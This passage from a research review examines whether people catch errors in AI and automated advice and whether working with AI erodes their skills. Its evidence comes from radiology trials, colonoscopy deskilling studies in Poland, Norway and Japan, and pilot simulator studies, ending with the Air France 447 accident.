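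The form of the advice also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 80.0% of cases with the list (counting only its first entry), compared with 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 30.4% with the reasoning.

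This is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps a list looks as if somebody has already weighed the alternatives. The figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without any advice, so they don't measure deference alone.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. Some of that gain came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people spot errors.

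People can also judge a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the false estimate. A test of image classification alone would have missed this. A controller would make a similar error by noticing that a sector is full but approving the extra flights anyway.

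Evidence from control rooms is thinner. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared operators in a simulated control room who had prioritised alarms and digital procedures with others who also had AI decision support. The AI group performed better overall in two scenarios, but in a more complex one the only difference was that it acknowledged more alarms. The comparison doesn't show what operators do when the AI is wrong. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts who use an accurate AI check less for themselves and consider fewer hypotheses. But results from doctors working alone on written cases are weak evidence about reactor crews, who can question one another, have procedures to follow and may well catch more errors.

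### Remedies and their costs

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people must think before taking advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For each pictured meal, their 199 online participants chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute with fewer carbohydrates. One version showed the AI's suggestion only after participants had given their own answer, which is an independent-first check. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked.

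These designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though people still followed some. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that lets operators choose their own settings should expect many of them to switch the check off, perhaps including those who need it most.

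A later approach is to warn people about particular recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

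That is roughly half the loss that the planted errors caused in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different models and may not be comparable. The traffic light also creates a new dependence, because it is automated too and helps only when the three models do not share the adviser's mistake. A physician who learns to look for the red light is practising a different skill from diagnosis, and may be no better at catching the adviser's mistake when the light wrongly stays green.

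Training can expose people to an automated system's failures before they encounter any at work. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnosis against the underlying readings. The researchers recorded which readings each participant opened. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant readings, when the aid was usually right.

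Participants generally still checked less than a full verification required, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. The experiment was too small to show that the training prevented such errors. More checking also takes time, nearly all of it spent on diagnoses that turn out to be right. The method is appealing because it can run in a simulator, away from live work.

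Brief returns to manual work may also help people notice automation failures. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated.

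The improvement required ten minutes of extra manual work while people were already doing two other tasks, which a busy operator may not have time for. The manual work plausibly helped by renewing people's attention and their sense of what the engines were doing, which would make it a remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem. It is unlikely that anyone regained a lost skill in ten minutes, and a pilot who has forgotten how to land by hand would need far more practice than that.

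### Learning a task with an AI at hand

The remedies so far rely on people being able to do the task if they make the effort. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people acquire that ability in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

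The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI scored higher because it had to resolve more errors. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

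People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of these people into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
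| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The group without AI averaged about two-thirds, so people in the last three rows seem to have learned as much as they would have without AI. Those who asked only about concepts were also nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. People who kept asking the AI to check and repair their code scored lowest. They looked busy and took the longest, but the AI diagnosed the problems for them.

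With two to seven people in each row, the percentages are rough. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or better programmers. Other experiments show a similar split and have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The paper also breaks down the results of the experiment whose students still did better unaided a week after working with AI. The gains were mainly among those who had asked for explanations, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

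Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina avoided self-selection in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) by deciding what help participants got. They again used choices about food. Participants who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing measurable, even when they had to make their own choice first. In a further experiment, participants who saw only an explanation and had to decide for themselves did learn. Having operators decide before they see the AI's answer may therefore help them catch errors without building their skill at catching later ones. Building that skill may sometimes require withholding the AI's answer.

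### When a human reviewer lowers accuracy

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, and the results cast doubt on whether a human check is worth having. According to a summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Margondai and colleagues conclude that unstructured human review of a stronger system lowers accuracy.

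They also cite a trial, which Sánchez describes in more detail, in which fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians were using the model as an adviser, not reviewing a finished answer. The trial did not establish why they gained so little from it, but they must have either failed to ask for good advice or not used the good advice they got.

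The mammography experiment can illustrate how the balance between catching wrong advice and rejecting right advice depends on the AI's error rate. The supposed AI was right in 70% of the 40 test cases. Weighting the two columns of the table accordingly gives an accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers and about 71% for very experienced ones, so only the very experienced readers did better than the AI, by about one percentage point. If the AI had been right in 98% of cases and the very experienced readers had behaved in the same way, they would have been right in about 82%. Most of their errors would have come from disagreeing with correct suggestions.

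For a high-reliability organisation, however, accuracy is the wrong target if some mistakes do much more harm than others. The skilled operator in the invented example of 1,000 recommendations stopped 15 of the 20 errors but also rejected 49 correct recommendations. That check is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which it surely does when the error overloads a sector and the rejection delays a flight. If the AI improved until only 2 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same operator would stop 1.5 errors on average and needlessly reject about 50 recommendations, so an error would have to do more than 33 times as much harm as a needless rejection. As the AI improves, justifying the check therefore takes either higher stakes or more skilled operators.

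The pooled averages also don't show how widely results varied between the experiments in the review. Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that are much weaker than current AI. In practice, people and AI can work well together. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reports assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and screen reading took 44% less work. The trial compared two ways of working, so it did not measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, or how the AI would have done alone.

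People add most when they have knowledge the AI lacks and can recognise the cases in which it matters. The nurses had such knowledge, since they found some cases easy that the algorithm got wrong, but they could not tell which cases those were. Effort also matters, as Margondai and colleagues show by describing an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Adding human approval to a strong AI does not by itself ensure that the approver has the relevant knowledge, recognises when it matters or makes the effort to check.

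### Rare errors and slow losses

In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. In the two trials that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, 50% of the advice was wrong for participants who received the errors. High error rates let experimenters test enough wrong suggestions with a manageable number of cases. To show each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions from an AI that errs in 1% of cases, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 1,200 mammograms per reader instead of 40. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, explains that its simulated AI was set to 75% accuracy so that it would make enough errors to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting it.

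At such error rates, people meet a bad suggestion every few minutes and have reason to become suspicious, so operators who see one a month may catch a smaller share. But no patient was at risk in these experiments, and a radiologist might look harder at a real patient's scan. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that wrong advice misleads trained people, and that some displays mislead them more than others, but weaker evidence of how many errors a given hospital or control centre would miss.

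The larger gap is that these experiments are short. Parasuraman and colleagues watched people for 90 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's session took about an hour. Even the more encouraging learning experiment followed people for only a week. None of them can measure how accepting an AI's advice every working day for a year affects an experienced operator. To measure that, researchers would have to assign operators to work with or without the AI for months and then test them all unaided, and an organisation may be reluctant to withhold a useful tool for that long. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments on repeated use. For now, evidence over months comes from hospitals that compared their doctors' unaided work before and after introducing AI, without assigning anyone at random.

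## Doctors' unaided performance after working with AI

Most of this evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Colonoscopy is convenient for studying deskilling because hospitals already record what each doctor finds and can switch the AI off for a day without stopping work. The two main studies, from Poland and Norway, reached different conclusions.

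### What the AI does and what the detection rate measures

The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the wall. The AI receives the same live picture as the doctor. It recognises the shape and structure of polyps and draws a green box round anything suspicious (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it.

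A single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas. Some never come into view, for example because they lie behind a fold, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. The AI's green boxes help only with the second kind, so the doctor still has to expose the whole wall of the colon.

The usual measure of how well a doctor performs colonoscopies is the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. International guidelines recommend at least 25%, and the US target is 35%.

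The adenoma detection rate is the share of all patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma. Unlike a hit rate, it includes patients who have none to find. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds it in 70% of them, the detection rate is 28%. The rate drops to 22% if the doctor finds only 55% of those cases. It also drops to 22% if the doctor's skill is unchanged but only about 31% of the next group of patients have an adenoma. False alarms don't lower the rate, so a doctor can raise it by removing more doubtful tissue.

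### A fall in Poland

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. The figures below come from Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, and from GI & Hepatology News.

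| Colonoscopies | Number | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

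Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. The doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each before the AI was introduced and 34 unaided ones afterwards, so chance variation is a good reason not to judge them individually. It is a less convincing explanation for a fall across all 1,443 colonoscopies.

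A change in the patients or the working conditions is harder to rule out. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised detection, because men more often have adenomas. But Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. It also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

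The last row of the table gives some support to Osmani's explanation. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before its introduction, and the rate for all colonoscopies afterwards was 24.0%. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Doctors could also have become less attentive in both cases, with the AI making up for only half of the loss. The study cannot separate these explanations.

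The choice of baseline also changes how useful the AI looks. Detection with the AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that some randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have got worse through using it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Those results could have the same problem if the doctors already worked with AI, so the trials would need to be checked for this.

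Even if AI caused the Polish fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. On average, each did only about 39 colonoscopies with AI during the three months, and kept practising without it. A doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like that quickly. Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Joel Troya and colleagues, which Zhou describes, found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when they had AI. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI's green box may search less thoroughly even when they know that it won't appear. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital might be able to correct a habit with a reminder.

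Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably in their letter about it, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise a task less when a tool reliably does it and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

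The number of advanced adenomas (those more likely to become cancer) that doctors found in Poland hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Perhaps they missed mainly small, low-risk growths, but there were too few cases to rule out a more serious loss. In their reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers said their study generated a hypothesis rather than a definitive answer.

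### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a study planned in advance, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics as the doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The seven inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the six experienced ones had done more than 1,000.

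The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of polyp size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after AI against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
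| Experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), but almost none of the gain lasted after they gave it up (odds ratio 1.03). Their overall rate was higher in the last phase because three of the doctors with the lowest rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them. If every doctor had kept his or her original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 36%.

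The inexperienced group could also have lost some skill without the study detecting it. The odds ratios in the table adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, these doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make finding a polyp more likely. The last phase also came an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice should have improved the doctors' detection.

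The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with no change or a modest decline. At the lower end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. Three of the six had a higher rate after working with AI, and three had a lower one. The group also saw fewer patients who were having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change could explain most of the one-point fall.

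The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If these doctors largely ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

### Why the results may differ

The Polish and Norwegian results could reflect the same true effect. The Polish interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89, and the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so a ratio of about 0.8 would fit both. With the Polish starting rate, that would mean a fall of about four percentage points.

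If there is a real difference, the timing of the tests may explain it. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian researchers averaged results over the whole last phase, so a doctor who searched carelessly for the first few weeks and then recovered would barely affect the average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Gan and Gan drew a similar distinction in their simulation, between detection on the day the checker fails and detection ten periods later. The Polish comparison is therefore more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden computer failure.

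The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 181 colonoscopies with AI before giving it up, more than four times the Polish average. If skill faded simply through lack of use, they should have lost more of it than the Polish doctors. This is another reason to suspect that any effect in Poland came from a change in attention.

The Polish and Norwegian studies also counted different things, as the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17,604 patients at a Chinese hospital, reported an adenoma detection rate of 27.3% without AI and 29.5% with it. The AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas of 5 millimetres or less and had no significant effect on advanced ones. If doctors come to rely on AI mostly for tiny growths, a loss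 of skill would show up in the Polish measure but hardly at all in the Norwegian one.

Other differences are harder to interpret. The centres used AI from different manufacturers. The Norwegian study included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish study excluded. The Norwegian study's planned phases gave each doctor a larger baseline, but every doctor went through them in the same order. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so neither can separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same months.

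### Other hospitals, trainees and the fear of losing skill

In a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors kept switching between working with AI and without it. The researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI, in patients they had matched on recorded characteristics. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change.

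This is evidence against a large, steady decline, but three years of practice could have hidden a smaller one. The matching may also have been imperfect. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across and that unmeasured differences between patients were a likelier explanation. If so, those differences could also have affected the comparison of unaided detection. He also acknowledged that it was hard to separate the direct effect of AI from any skill the doctors had gained through it, because they used both methods throughout.

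Orzeszko and colleagues compared six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors had an average detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Trainees might have been expected to suffer most from working with AI, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on. But the AI's green box appears while the trainee is still looking at the picture, so it may give immediate feedback on what he or she has overlooked. With only three doctors in each group, however, one or two unusually good trainees could produce this gap without any help from the AI. Earlier research cited in the paper found that trainees' rates can range from 14% to 36%.

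Evidence from other specialties is scarcer. Sánchez's review accepted studies from any field of medicine, including tests of unaided performance after exposure to AI. Among the nine studies behind its main findings, only the Polish one measured whether doctors had kept their skill, so its conclusions about lost skill rest on colonoscopy alone. The review was selective and left out the Norwegian trial, so it may have missed others. A similar change in attention is plausible in radiologists and pathologists, who also search images for abnormalities. It is much harder to extend the result to a controller deciding on a reroute.

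*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey from June 2026 in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't measure skill loss. A worried doctor may take care to keep practising, and one who has lost skill may not notice. Researchers can also misjudge who is at risk. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected than they appeared to be.

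### A study that could settle the matter

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs a national network of hospitals, has shown that a large randomised rollout is possible. It gave polyp-detection AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 that did not receive it, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study reported no test of how the doctors with AI performed without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, called deskilling an open question.

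A staggered rollout with repeated unaided tests could show whether working with AI weakens doctors' unaided detection. For example, 24 hospitals could receive the AI in four groups of six, in random order, with a new group starting every six months. All of them would record unaided detection before receiving the AI, and each would switch it off on randomly chosen days afterwards. Researchers could then compare detection on those days with detection on ordinary days in the same month at hospitals still waiting for the AI. The first group would have used the AI for 18 months when the last group was about to start, so the results would show whether any loss grew with time.

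Researchers could use the waiting hospitals to detect changes that affect everyone, such as a new guideline, but not changes that come with the AI, such as a heavier workload. They would therefore also have to record how many patients each doctor saw and how long each inspection took. Some hospitals could later stop using the AI for several months so that researchers could measure how quickly doctors recover. A simple crossover trial, in which half of the doctors start with AI and half without and then swap, would be less informative because after the swap there would be no group that had never used AI.

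By the standard formula, the study would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each to detect a fall half that size. Variation among doctors and hospitals would raise both numbers. The veterans' hospitals do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so switching the AI off for one in twenty would provide 12,000.

Researchers could also have every doctor search the same recorded colonoscopies at regular intervals, after experts have identified the polyps. This would give a true hit rate and false-alarm rate, undistorted by changes in the patients. But a recording can't show whether the doctor would have exposed the whole bowel wall, and people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so the AI-off days would still be necessary.

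Switching the AI off may mean a worse examination for some patients. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, found that no randomised trial had yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Timing may be the greater practical obstacle, because the comparison needs hospitals that have yet to receive the AI. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy it for all its facilities.

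## Pilot skill studies, accidents and cases of lost expertise

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots and flight computers for decades, while hospitals have had polyp-detection AI for only a few years. If routine automation wears down skill over a career, the effect should be visible in pilots. An autopilot acts instead of advising, but pilots still supervise a reliable machine for years and must occasionally take over. That is much of what organisations ask of people who check an AI.

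### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew into an airport that was new to most of them, with a co-pilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

The pilots flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude five times in 48. This happened once with the autopilot on, but the difference could be due to chance.

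The pilots had more trouble navigating. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next, and had the pilots use radio beacons instead. Not counting lapses in altitude and speed, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without an error.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
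|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the approach | 6 |

Nearly all of them could still work the equipment. The more serious errors came when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

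Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. This part of the study most resembles checking an AI, because the pilots had no alert showing them which source to distrust.

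The researchers concluded that hand-eye skills survive long use of automation better than the thinking that manual flight requires. However, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none ever practised navigating by beacon without the computer, so their navigation may have been worse simply from lack of practice. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence that the two kinds of skill fade at different rates. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures.

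About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 16 Boeing 747 pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, although with so few pilots the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do the task themselves. It is also possible that some people are just less attentive, with or without a computer. It was similarly unclear in the colonoscopy studies whether doctors had lost skill or had stopped searching as carefully.

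### Recent practice and total experience

If skill depends on use, a pilot's practice in the last few weeks should matter more than the length of their career. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline. In a Boeing 737 simulator, they flew an approach by hand on one engine, in a crosswind and without a flight director, and then abandoned the landing. All of them had just passed a licence check, but examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak.

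In Ebbatson's study, pilots who had flown more extended approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed. They had flown between none and ten. The correlation was about 0.44, so recent practice accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences between pilots in airspeed control. Total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of performance. Ebbatson compared dozens of measures, some of which would correlate by chance, but the link between recent practice and airspeed control was one of the strongest results. Poor speed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators blame on manual flying.

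Ebbatson acknowledged that pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. Good pilots may do it more because they enjoy it or feel safe doing it, so practice could be a result of skill as well as a cause. *Flying the Needles*, by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), largely avoided this problem because how often its pilots landed depended mostly on the routes they flew. A European airline's rostering department picked 126 pilots at random from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. The details in the table come from *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same pilots by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018).

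| Pilots | Number | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown in Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud. The pilots had to follow the radio signals that mark the correct path to the runway. Long-haul pilots strayed further from that path than short-haul pilots, even though the long-haul first officers had twice as many hours as their short-haul counterparts. Whether a pilot flew in the long-haul or short-haul fleet predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

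The two fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340, and each group took the test in a simulator of the aircraft it flew. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they accept that the aircraft could explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that pilots need recent practice, but it did not compare pilots who used more automation with pilots who used less. Both fleets were highly automated, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long.

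None of these researchers followed the same pilots over time. Gan and Gan point out that the aviation and colonoscopy studies do not establish whether a change in practice alters later unaided detection, or how long retraining takes to restore it. Other evidence suggests that the weakness is not limited to one airline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and found that their performance was below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate.

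### Air France 447

For the last instrument failure in their study, Casner and colleagues blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Of the 16 pilots, 15 identified the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. A similar fault had preceded the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, on 1 June 2009. The account below follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

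The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors, the aircraft's computers received conflicting airspeeds. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot at the controls raised it instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed, and at 2:10:51 a continuing stall warning began. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

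The pilots knew they had lost reliable speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for it, and they did not realise the aircraft was stalling. The BEA thought the co-pilot at the controls may have believed he was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

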